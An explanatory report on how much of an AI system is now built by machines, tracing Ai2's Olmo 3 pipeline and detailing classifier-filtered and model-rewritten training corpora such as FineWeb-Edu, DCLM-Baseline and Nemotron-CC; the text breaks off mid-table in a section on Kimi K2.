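# Which Parts of an AI System Are Already Designed by Machines

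## The parts of an AI system and how to count the machine's share

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and chat assistants are built on such models. Laboratories make one in stages, with different teams working on the parts: a body of text to learn from, a design for the network, settings for the training run, low-level code for the chips, records of which answers are better, tests, and a version efficient enough to answer users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning still need a lot of human labour for the first round of labelling. Other models and search algorithms have begun to do much of the remaining work, more for some parts than for others.

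The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes details of how it builds its models that most laboratories keep to themselves, so its model Olmo 3 is a good one to follow from beginning to end. Ai2 released it in November 2025 along with what the *Olmo 3* announcement calls the model flow, "every stage, checkpoint, dataset, and dependency". The model comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called weights).

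### From raw text to a user's screen

The training corpus comes first. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, and non-English pages, which left 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies cut this to 9.7 billion. The team added academic PDFs, computer code and pages of mathematics, and drew a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens from the whole pool. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Web pages made up 76% of the corpus.

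The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers and operations. Olmo 3 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, and it largely follows the institute's previous model, Olmo 2. Its main new feature saves computation by letting each token draw only on the 4,096 tokens before it in three of every four layers. In the remaining layers, each token can draw on all the preceding text.

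Training then sets the weights by gradient descent. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The training program computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight w, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Real training runs use refinements of this rule. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, each step averaged over about 4 million tokens, and the run took well over a million steps. No person picks any of the weights, which was also true of small networks in the 1980s. In that sense every neural network is already machine-made, and the open question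 is who designs the rest of the system.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people or programs fix outside the learning process. Ai2 set its peak at 0.0003 for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model and 0.0006 for the larger, 32-billion-parameter one. The team partly improvised the schedule by which the rate falls. It had planned to train the smaller model on 5 trillion tokens but stretched the second half of the schedule to cover the full corpus, and it cut the larger model's run short at 5.5 trillion tokens.

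All this arithmetic runs on accelerator chips through kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A better kernel gives the same answer sooner. Ettinger and colleagues used custom kernels for attention (the step in which tokens draw on earlier tokens) and an automatic compiler for much of the rest. With these, the smaller model processed 7,700 tokens per second on each chip, about 43% of the hardware's theoretical maximum. The larger model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of its reasoning version. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million.

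After this first training, the model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Ai2 trained it further on worked examples, then on preference data, which records which of two answers is better, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for good answers. The team evaluated the model at every stage. It assembled 43 benchmark tasks to guide the development of the base model and set aside four more benchmarks, which it did not look at before release. To choose among finished candidates, the staff also questioned each one and read its replies, which they call a "vibe-test".

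The last part is the serving model, which answers users. Nextcloud, an open-source office platform whose customers include Germany's federal government, bundles Olmo 3 with its software for running AI locally. Size was a large part of the choice, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (2026). Marcel Klehr, an engineer at Nextcloud, did not want to assume that customers had 16 or 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, so Nextcloud gives them the 7-billion-parameter model. When an employee asks for help with a draft, the answer may come from this small model, running on a machine the employer controls.

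### Four kinds of machine contribution

"AI helped to build it" can mean several things, and Olmo 3 has an example of each.

| Kind | What happens | Example in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-filtered | A learned score keeps or discards existing material | A classifier scored web pages for quality; a later training stage drew on the top 10% |
| Machine-searched | An algorithm picks a design from options that people laid out | An optimizer chose how much text to take from each of 24 web topics |
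| Machine-generated | A model produces text, code or a design toward a goal that people set | Alibaba's Qwen3 model rewrote mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens of training text |
| Machine-judged | A model scores, ranks or accepts in place of a person | Qwen3 32B marked chat answers from 0 to 1 during reinforcement learning |

A program that deletes pages with too many symbols applies a rule that a person wrote and uses no learned score. Most of the cut from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion came from rules like this (the language detector is an exception), so it would be wrong to call the whole reduction machine-filtered. Whether a machine is searching or generating depends on who drew up the options. According to *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), automated machine-learning research long meant choosing values inside a space that researchers had specified. A model that writes new code,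 however, can arrive at a design that nobody listed. One dataset can also belong to several rows. For example, the mathematical pages that Qwen3 rewrote had already passed through a quality classifier.

The four labels don't settle who was in charge, so for every case we also ask who set the goal and who accepted the result. Turing Post, a newsletter that began a series on AI building AI in September 2026, similarly distinguishes between what is being improved and which decisions the AI may make. A model may be free to choose how to write a kernel and still need detailed guidance on what to research.

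People and models did different parts of the work when Ai2 removed private information from its PDFs. Human annotators worked out which types of document are not meant for the public. A bank statement is one example, while a conference paper is meant to be public even though it may also give a person's name and employer. Google's Gemma 3 models then flagged each document's type and contents based on its opening. The team wrote rules that used these flags to decide which documents to remove, and the rules removed 4.9% of about 156 million. People set the goal and accepted the filter as a whole, but they judged almost none of the documents individually.

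### Why the denominator matters

Suppose a small laboratory gathers several thousand web pages and has a language model write a few hundred more. A classifier scores every page out of 100, and the laboratory keeps those with 60 or more. A thousand pages remain, 800 from the web and 200 from the model. The corpus is 100% machine-filtered, because every page had to pass the classifier, and 20% machine-generated. One employee chose the cutoff of 60, and a cutoff of 70 would have produced a different corpus.

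Now suppose the web pages average 500 words and the model's pages average 2,000. Each group then contributes 400,000 words, and the same corpus is 50% machine-generated by length. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the share of decisions that machines made. That would require counting the decisions, which hardly anybody does.

Real corpora produce gaps at least as wide. After the main training run, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, in a stage it calls midtraining. Some of that text was multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made from Reddit threads. Because the questions are so short, they make up 43% of the documents in the midtraining mix but 5.9% of the tokens. Together, the sources that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic come to about 57.5% of the midtraining tokens, but about 1% of all the tokens in base training.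 Someone could therefore make Olmo 3 sound more or less machine-written by choosing which of these last two percentages to quote.

Even the "synthetic" label needs interpretation. One source marked synthetic, at 5% of the mix, is Flan, a collection that puts existing test questions into templates. Without it, the synthetic share falls to a little over half. The count of synthetic sources also leaves out text that a chatbot wrote and a person posted online, and web pages collected up to the end of 2024 must include some. The 1% is therefore best read as the share that Ai2 added on purpose. The laboratories' own figures for AI-written code need similar interpretation.

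### Proxy scores

An algorithm that chooses among hundreds of designs needs a score for each one quickly. The designers' real goal, such as a model that people find useful, is slow to measure and hard to define, so they optimize a proxy score, a measurable quantity that stands in for that goal. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), researchers at UC Berkeley write that AI-driven discovery depends on reliable verifiers that can check each candidate. Computer systems research suits this approach well because anyone can run a candidate program on a fixed workload and time it, and few other parts of an AI system can be tested as cleanly.

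Ai2's search for the best mixture of topics had to build its test out of substitutes. Training a full-size model on every candidate mixture was out of the question, so Ettinger and colleagues trained a swarm of models with 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the larger Olmo, each on a different mixture. Their rule of thumb was five models per domain, or about 120 for 24 topics. Models this small do no better than chance on many benchmarks, so the team replaced the usual percentage of right answers with bits per byte:

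BPB = −log₂ p(correct answer) ÷ (length of the answer in bytes)

If an answer is four bytes long, a model that gives it a probability of 1/256 scores 8 ÷ 4 = 2 bits per byte, and one that gives it 1/16 scores 1. Both models would nearly always answer wrongly, so their accuracy would be almost the same, but the second is clearly closer. The team then fitted a regression for each task to predict the score from the mixture. An optimizer searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, within limits the researchers had set beforehand, including a cap on how many times any text could repeat.

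The optimized proportions leaned heavily towards science and software. In a trial with 1-billion-parameter models, they improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte over the web's natural proportions, though 13 of the 54 tasks got worse. That is decent evidence that the tiny models were a useful guide, at least up to that size. But when the team tried the optimized proportions again in midtraining, they did no better than the natural ones, and the team dropped them.

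A worse failure is for the proxy to rise while the real goal falls, which economists call Goodhart's law. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately produced a small case of it using two benchmarks. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, while AlpacaEval has a judge model compare chat answers for overall quality. When the team ran reinforcement learning on IFEval-style tasks alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores, as the model got better at following the letter of an instruction and worse at conversation. Training on a mixture of tasks, with a judge model scoring the chat answers, kept both scores up.

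The mixture may only have postponed the problem. Ai2 later continued the same reinforcement learning for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think. Its IFEval score rose from 89.0 to 93.8, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, much more than the benchmark's usual run-to-run variation of a little over one point. Mathematics and reasoning scores mostly improved, so Ai2 had good reason to prefer the new version. But AlpacaEval is also a proxy, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether users would prefer it too.

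### An early inventory

In July 2022 Thomas Woodside made the first sustained attempt to list such cases, in a post called *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk. He gave seven examples, including neural networks that designed other networks' architectures, Google's use of reinforcement learning to optimize its AI chips, and machine learning inside a compiler. He presented them as recursive self-improvement already under way, but noted that they all relied on humans to work. He kept a list because the examples came from scattered research areas and he thought nobody was tracking them together.

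A follow-up that December, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, listed eleven examples from 2022, two of which, on Nvidia's chip design and on compilers, had already appeared in the July post. Nvidia had used reinforcement learning to generate nearly 13,000 circuits in its newest graphics chips, DeepMind had found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, and Anthropic had replaced human feedback with feedback from a language model. Woodside observed that it was already common by then to improve language models with the output of language models.

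The list moved to its own website at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, as *Examples of AI Improving AI* (2023), and grew to 39 entries. Its columns give each entry's description, source, date, authors, affiliations and submitter. It has no column for categories, but the introduction loosely sorts the field into systems that improve themselves, those that improve other systems, and those that improve inputs such as hardware. Several of the later entries fit easily into the parts of Olmo 3: GPT-4 searching for network architectures (April 2023), language models helping to automate machine-learning experiments (May), and a Meta model that generated and filtered training data for a stronger one (August). Three of the ten newest entries are about writing prompts, which changes how people use a finished model but not its weights.

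Woodside warned that the table was not exhaustive, and a reader of the December post added that published papers cover only a fraction of what goes on. Each row records that somebody did something at least once, but not how much of the work it accounted for. For example, the entry that lists nearly 13,000 circuits does not give the total on the chip.

Woodside last updated the page on 2 October 2023. Most of its entries describe one technique applied to one part of an AI system. By March 2026, *ASI-Evolve* (2026) had applied a single system of AI agents to training data, architectures and learning algorithms.

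## Filtering the training text: FineWeb-Edu

Developers have used classifiers to pick web text since at least GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-3's filter to prefer pages resembling Wikipedia, books and sites that Reddit users had linked to. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, documented a newer method in which the classifier learns from a language model's judgments. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens of English web text, and FineWeb-Edu, the 1.3 trillion of those tokens that a classifier rated as educational. Meta and Microsoft had already used the technique for Llama 3 and Phi-3 but kept their data private.

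### From the crawl to 15 trillion tokens

The team began with 96 snapshots from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page keeps a lot of menus and boilerplate, so the team extracted the text from the original HTML instead. A blocklist removed adult sites, a language classifier kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, and published rules removed repetitive and badly formed pages. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

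Next came deduplication, using a method called MinHash. The program splits each page into overlapping five-word sequences, turns each sequence into a number with a hash function, and keeps only the smallest number. If two pages have a fraction s of their sequences in common, their smallest numbers match with probability s. The team used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group:

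P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The method catches only about 5% of pairs that are 50% alike, but 77% of pairs that are 75% alike and 98.8% of pairs that are 85% alike.

At first the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, working back from the newest. That left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them did hardly better than models trained on the original text. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that the team kept was worse training material than the 90% it removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online and appear in many crawls. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced clearly better models.

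Penedo and colleagues also used the two versions of the 2013 snapshot as samples of better and worse text. They compared the versions on more than 50 statistics, drew up 16 candidate rules, and tested the rules by training models on the filtered text. They kept three rules, one of which drops pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. These three rules, together with some from an older dataset, C4, reduced FineWeb to 15 trillion tokens.

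### Grading pages for educational value

Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, then graded 460,000 pages from one snapshot on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompt told it to add up points for these criteria:

1. The page has some basic information on educational topics, even if it also has advertising.
2. It addresses matters pertinent to education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganized way.
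3. It is coherent, suitable for educational use, and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial for grade school, with substantial content and a clear, consistent style.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school, with detailed reasoning and nothing too complex.

Llama also had to justify each score in up to 100 words. The team specified school-level material so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

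Running a model of that size over trillions of tokens would take too much computation, so the team trained a small model to replace it. An existing embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression learned to predict Llama's grade from those numbers. The team fitted the regression on 410,000 of the grades and checked it on the other 50,000. At a cut-off of 3, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed pages and false alarms, was 82%. That score measures agreement with Llama, whose grades the team treated as correct. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips.

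Penedo and colleagues tried several cut-offs and chose 3, which best balanced scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning against scores on other tests such as HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The 1.3 trillion tokens that passed are 8.7% of FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu was therefore filtered entirely by machine, using machine-judged samples, although Llama wrote none of the text. Of the 36 trillion tokens, deduplication removed 16 trillion, the later rules about 5 trillion, and the classifier 13.7 trillion.

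To measure the effect, the team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus and kept everything else the same. Switching to FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, where guessing would get 25%. On ARC, a set of science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. These are large gains for a change of data alone, but ARC's questions come from grade-school exams and grade-school teaching material scores higher under the prompt, so the filter favors the kind of material that ARC tests. The team acknowledged that an evaluation closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

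### DataComp-LM: a simpler classifier

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned data selection into a contest. Everyone starts from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and trains a model with a fixed recipe, so differences in the scores come from the data. The organizers ran 416 baseline experiments. One set compared filtering methods by training models with 1.4 billion parameters and averaging their scores over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100. Filtering with rules alone gave a score of 27.5. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised this to 28.6, but the best result, 30.2, came from fastText, a classifier that looks at little more than single words and pairs of adjacent words.

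The team trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, which served as the bad examples. The good examples were instructions with answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The team then kept the 10% of documents that the classifier scored highest.

In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, this recipe scored 41.0. Keeping 15% of pages instead of 10% lowered the score to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7. Replacing the good examples with Wikipedia articles lowered it to 35.7. The team could not properly study how much scores vary between runs, so small differences may be noise, but the five-point drop with Wikipedia suggests that people's choice of good examples matters a great deal.

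The finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. The classifier accounts for only part of that reduction. When Mohri and two colleagues at Stanford later ran the same pipeline on a sample of the pool, language detection and rules cut the text to 13%, and deduplication and the quality classifier then cut it to 2.1%.

Which of the two datasets is better depends on the test. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens from each, and got 51% on MMLU with DCLM-Baseline and 37% with FineWeb-Edu. Yet *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small Hugging Face model, reports better results with FineWeb-Edu on MMLU and ARC, and with DCLM on HellaSwag and a test of common sense. The SmolLM2 team tried several proportions and chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

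### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Evidence on current practice comes from the more open developers, who describe classifiers like these as routine. The classifiers now do more than accept or reject a page.

Developers often tighten the standard as training goes on. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small model, describes filtering DCLM text with Hugging Face's educational classifier, using a cut-off of 2.75 in the first stage and 3.2 in the second. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scorer, trained on pages that people had annotated. Late in training, the developers kept only the top 50% and then the top 35%. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that Nvidia instead sorts its web text into quality groups and gives the better groups more weight. In the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), quality-filtered web text and synthetic text made from web pages together supplied about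 49% of the tokens in the first three-quarters of pretraining and 38% in the rest.

Of these web corpora, Olmo 3's is the most finely divided. Ettinger and colleagues used a fastText classifier to rank the pages within each of the 24 topics into 20 tiers, making 480 groups. The classifier's examples of good text came from the same two sources as DCLM's, plus two collections of chatbot conversations. The search with tiny models, described earlier, then set each topic's share.

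Automatic mixing of this kind is difficult in practice because developers keep changing their datasets during the search. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ai2 handled this. When a dataset changes, the team freezes the proportions among the unaffected ones, treats them as a single block, and searches only over that block and whatever is new. In a trial with five rounds of changes, ending with 64 domains, this took 74% fewer training runs than starting over each time and kept 95% of the benefit. The resulting mixture beat the natural proportions by 11.6% on the team's tasks.

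Chen and colleagues also checked whether small models predict which mixtures work best for larger ones, by comparing the rankings of mixtures from small models with those from models with 1 billion parameters. The correlation was above 0.89 for models with at least 15 million parameters but only 0.73 for models with 1 million, a size that an earlier method had recommended. Even a fully automatic search can therefore go wrong if someone chooses too small a test model.

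### Moving the cut-off

A stricter cut-off gives better text but less of it, and a long training run may then have to repeat what is left. FineWeb's figures make this easy to work through. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a report on another filtered web dataset, a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion at a cut-off of 3. Dividing the length of a run by the tokens available gives the number of passes over the data:

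| Cut-off | Tokens kept | Passes in a 1-trillion-token run | Passes in a 6-trillion-token run | Passes in a 20-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 trillion | 0.07 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 trillion | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1.3 trillion | 0.8 | 4.6 | 15.4 |

Chen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that up to about four passes over the same text do almost no harm. For a run of 1 trillion tokens, the stricter cut-off therefore does no harm through repetition. At 6 trillion, about the length of Olmo 3's run, the model would make slightly more than four passes. At 20 trillion, roughly the length of Nemotron 3 Ultra's, it would read every page fifteen times, and a cut-off of 2 looks safer. A laboratory would usually add other sources, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

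*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares repeated passes over strictly filtered DCLM text with a single pass over more loosely filtered text. The strictly filtered text remained useful over more passes when the model had more training tokens per parameter, so strict filtering suits small models with long training runs.

Ai2 repeated the highest-scoring text instead of keeping one copy of everything above a cut-off. Suppose a laboratory has 1 trillion tokens and wants 250 billion. A plain cut-off would take the best quarter once. The laboratory could instead take the best 5% three times, for 150 billion tokens, and the next 10% once, for another 100 billion. In experiments on this problem, Ettinger and colleagues got better results by repeating the top 5% than by taking the top quarter once. For Olmo 3, they removed nearly all duplicates from the web text, then repeated high-scoring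 text, with at most seven copies. A separate curve for each topic set the number of copies according to the classifier's score.

With enough computing power, it may be best not to filter the training text at all. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on all six until further training stopped helping. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample. Large models even improved when the researchers added pages with shuffled words, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

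Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to all 240 trillion tokens in the DCLM pool and estimate that raw text would overtake text passed through a standard set of filters at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond their samples, which held at most 10 billion tokens. For now, they say, filtering still matters wherever computing power is scarce. But their results suggest that much of what classifiers discard is useful text that today's models are too small, or trained too briefly, to exploit.

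### One model's taste

The main objection to quality classifiers, that they treat a particular taste as quality, predates the use of language models as graders. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. Its scores also did not align with factuality ratings for news sources, standardized test scores or literary awards.

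Hugging Face found that the classifier skewed FineWeb-Edu towards pages on education, history and culture and away from pages on business, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues also measured how well models trained on each corpus predict different kinds of text, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

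| Text | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in the dataset's "white" group | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in its African American English group | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Both groups of tweets became much harder to predict, so most of the effect probably comes from the loss of informal writing in general. But perplexity rose by a factor of 2.3 for African American English and 2.0 for the other group, which widened a gap that was already large.

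Style affects the scores as well. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from rejected to accepted at a cut-off of 3. Some of that rise is legitimate, since Llama was prompted to award points for coherence and clear style, and a tidier page may teach better. The researchers also had students grade 100 pages by the same criteria. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, but the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller.

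Some developers reply that "quality" was never supposed to mean merit. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, and adds that this is only a proxy for benchmark scores. Li and colleagues likewise found that human judgments of quality were of limited value for choosing training text. If the aim is a capable model, readers' admiration for a page is not in itself a reason to include it.

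Other developers have changed the method. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) sets a separate cut-off for each subject, so that pages about travel are compared with other pages about travel and not with physics tutorials. Ai2 gets the same effect by ranking pages within each topic. For Korean text, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) sets thresholds to remove clearly bad pages without trying to select the best. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) provides some evidence for this approach. It found that classifiers help mainly by discarding bad text, and that the text they keep does not particularly resemble their good examples.

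These changes deal with topics better than with dialects. Text about cooking in African American English still competes with formal recipe pages, so a separate cut-off for cooking doesn't help. Automatic mixing is unlikely to correct this either. Chen and colleagues tuned their mixtures on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering, and a model could become much worse at understanding a dialect without scoring much lower on those tasks.

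### What people still choose

Machines decide which individual pages to keep, but people write the criteria. Hugging Face used a prompt about schoolchildren, and Ai2 used a set of good examples that included chatbot conversations. People also choose the cut-off or, for Olmo 3, the maximum number of copies, usually after training test models and comparing their scores.

People also choose the sources. For the main training run, Ettinger and colleagues considered only sources with enough text to make a difference, and they saved question-and-answer data for later because it has an outsized effect on test results. When searching for the best mix of programming languages, they fixed the split at 75% web text and 25% code and let the algorithm choose only within the code. They also chose the tests that guided the search. When they switched to tests that emphasized question answering, mathematics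 or code, the same procedure produced a different mixture each time.

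## Writing the training text: Nemotron-CC

A developer can have a language model write new versions of the pages that survive a strict filter, instead of repeating the same pages in training. Nvidia, the chip company, did this for its own models. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens made from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl. About 4.4 trillion of those tokens come straight from web pages, and a language model wrote the other 1.9 trillion, or 30%. The team wanted enough text for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. It estimated that FineWeb-Edu had only 0.2 trillion unique tokens and DCLM-Baseline 1 trillion, because about 80% of each was near-duplicates.

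### Sorting the pages

Nvidia first graded every page with three classifiers. It trained two with Hugging Face's method and sample of pages, but with grades from Mistral's 8x22B model and its own Nemotron 340B instead of Llama. The third was DCLM's fastText classifier. Nvidia used each classifier's scores to rank all the pages and divide them into 20 equal buckets, numbered 0 to 19, then gave each page the highest of its three numbers. A page therefore reached the top bucket if any classifier ranked it in the best 5%.

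Combining classifiers selects much more text because the classifiers disagree so often. In one snapshot, Su and colleagues found that only 10% of the pages rated highly by either FineWeb-Edu's classifier or DCLM's were rated highly by both. On a sample of 13 snapshots, the combined method labelled 25% of tokens as high quality, while no single classifier labelled more than 14%. Models trained on the larger selection did at least as well on average.

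To sort the buckets into five grades, the team tested each one by taking a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and training it on 50 billion more tokens, about a third of them from that bucket. The team then grouped the buckets by the models' test scores. The top bucket did far better than the rest and became the "high" grade, with 553 billion tokens. The bottom seven became "low", with 402 billion.

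The team also found that its hand-written rules removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. It stopped applying those rules to high-quality pages, so a learned score replaced the human rules for those pages.

### Five ways to rewrite a page

Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, did all the rewriting. It rewrote low-quality pages to remove errors and clutter, and high-quality pages to produce more varied text from the same information.

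| Grade of page | Prompt | What the model writes | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wikipedia style | A paraphrase in the style of an encyclopedia | 336.3 |
| High | Wikipedia style | The same | 372.9 |
| High | Diverse QA pairs | Up to eight questions with answers | 499.5 |
| High | Distill | A shorter, clearer version | 157.6 |
| High | Extract knowledge | A textbook-like passage that leaves out anything uninformative | 303.6 |
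| High | Knowledge list | A list of the main facts and figures | 203.2 |

Nvidia skipped the middle grades for lack of time and computing power. It split pages into segments before giving them to the model because the model dropped details from longer texts. The Distill prompt included the instruction to "only include information that is present in the original text", and the Extract knowledge prompt also prohibited adding information. A program then deleted stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:" and discarded results shorter than 50 tokens.

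The questions come in several forms. One asks whether flossing prevents cavities, gum disease, both or neither. The program attaches the questions to the end of the original segment, so the 499.5 billion tokens in that row probably include a lot of original text that the model did not write.

### How much the rewriting helped

Su and colleagues tested the rewriting by training models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each and averaging their scores on ten tests. Rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1, and the team suspected that the rewriting had introduced some misinformation. For high-quality pages, they compared a model trained on eight passes over the originals with one trained on four passes, plus synthetic versions in place of the other four. The model trained with synthetic versions averaged 56.7,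 and the one trained only on the originals averaged 55.8.

These gains are modest, but Nvidia's headline result is larger. A model trained on a 1.1-trillion-token selection of the best pages and their question-and-answer versions scored 59.0 on MMLU, against 53.4 for one trained on DCLM-Baseline. The two corpora also differ in their classifiers and deduplication, so the rewriting accounts for only part of the gap. Nvidia also trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and it beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU and by half a point on average.

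The team did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate or faithful to its sources. This is a serious gap, because the prompts were meant to preserve the facts and a person could have checked a sample of a few hundred passages.

### Nvidia's later corpora

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, from August 2025, included a second version of the corpus. Qwen3-30B-A3B did the new rewriting, and Nvidia translated the question-and-answer text into 15 languages. By then language models had produced 2.5 trillion of the corpus's 5.9 trillion tokens, or 43%. In Nvidia's test, training on the translated text raised the average score on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, by 10 points over training on multilingual web text alone.

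*Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025) extended the rewriting to the medium-high grade, which added 2.1 trillion tokens. Nvidia also had Qwen3 translate foreign web pages into English and passed the translations through its quality classifiers. The team noticed only after training had started that the classifiers were giving high scores to translated advertisements and small talk. It had a language model filter the translated text again before release, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens.

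Several of the newest datasets target particular skills. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia generated questions modelled on the training examples of many public benchmarks. In a 100-billion-token trial, adding these questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, but raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by less than 2 points. A set of legal texts and questions raised the average score on LegalBench from 64.6 to 74.7. Some of the tasks in that set also come from existing legal datasets, so part of the gain may be due to familiarity with the types of question.

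Nvidia's largest batch of synthetic text so far is mostly unused. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes 2.83 trillion tokens of translated text in 22 Indian languages. For twelve of the languages, Google's Gemma 4 31B translated each English document, scored its own translation from 0 to 100, and rewrote anything below 75. Nvidia acknowledges that the model may favor its own work. People reviewed a sample to improve the prompts and checks. The Nemotron model's Indian-language training stage set aside only 10 billion tokens for Indian-language text, synthetic and natural combined, less than 0.4% of the amount generated. Scores on five Indian-language tests still rose by 5 to 10 points, though Nvidia can't tell how much came from the synthetic text.

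### Textbooks for Phi-4, paraphrases for Kimi K2

Microsoft's Phi models rely much more on text written by a model. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, which was trained on about 27 billion tokens. About 20 billion of these were new "textbook-like" text on 20,000 topics that the researchers picked, and the only non-synthetic part was 6 billion tokens of code.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) defends this approach by arguing that synthetic text can be easier for a model to learn from. People usually go back and forth when solving a mathematics problem, so the first line of a written solution may depend on something worked out much later. A language model has to predict the text in order, and a synthetic solution can present each step before the steps that depend on it. Microsoft's training mix for Phi-4, measured in tokens, was 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web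 pages, 15% ordinary web text, 20% code and 10% acquired material such as books. The synthetic text contained about 290 billion unique tokens, so the model went over it nearly 14 times, far more than the four passes that earlier research found almost harmless.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, used rewriting to avoid that kind of repetition. Its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a model rewrites a document passage by passage, in varied styles and from varied perspectives, and a further check compares the meaning with the original. Moonshot tested three ways of using the same encyclopedia text and measured the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

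| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA score |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 10 | 23.8% |
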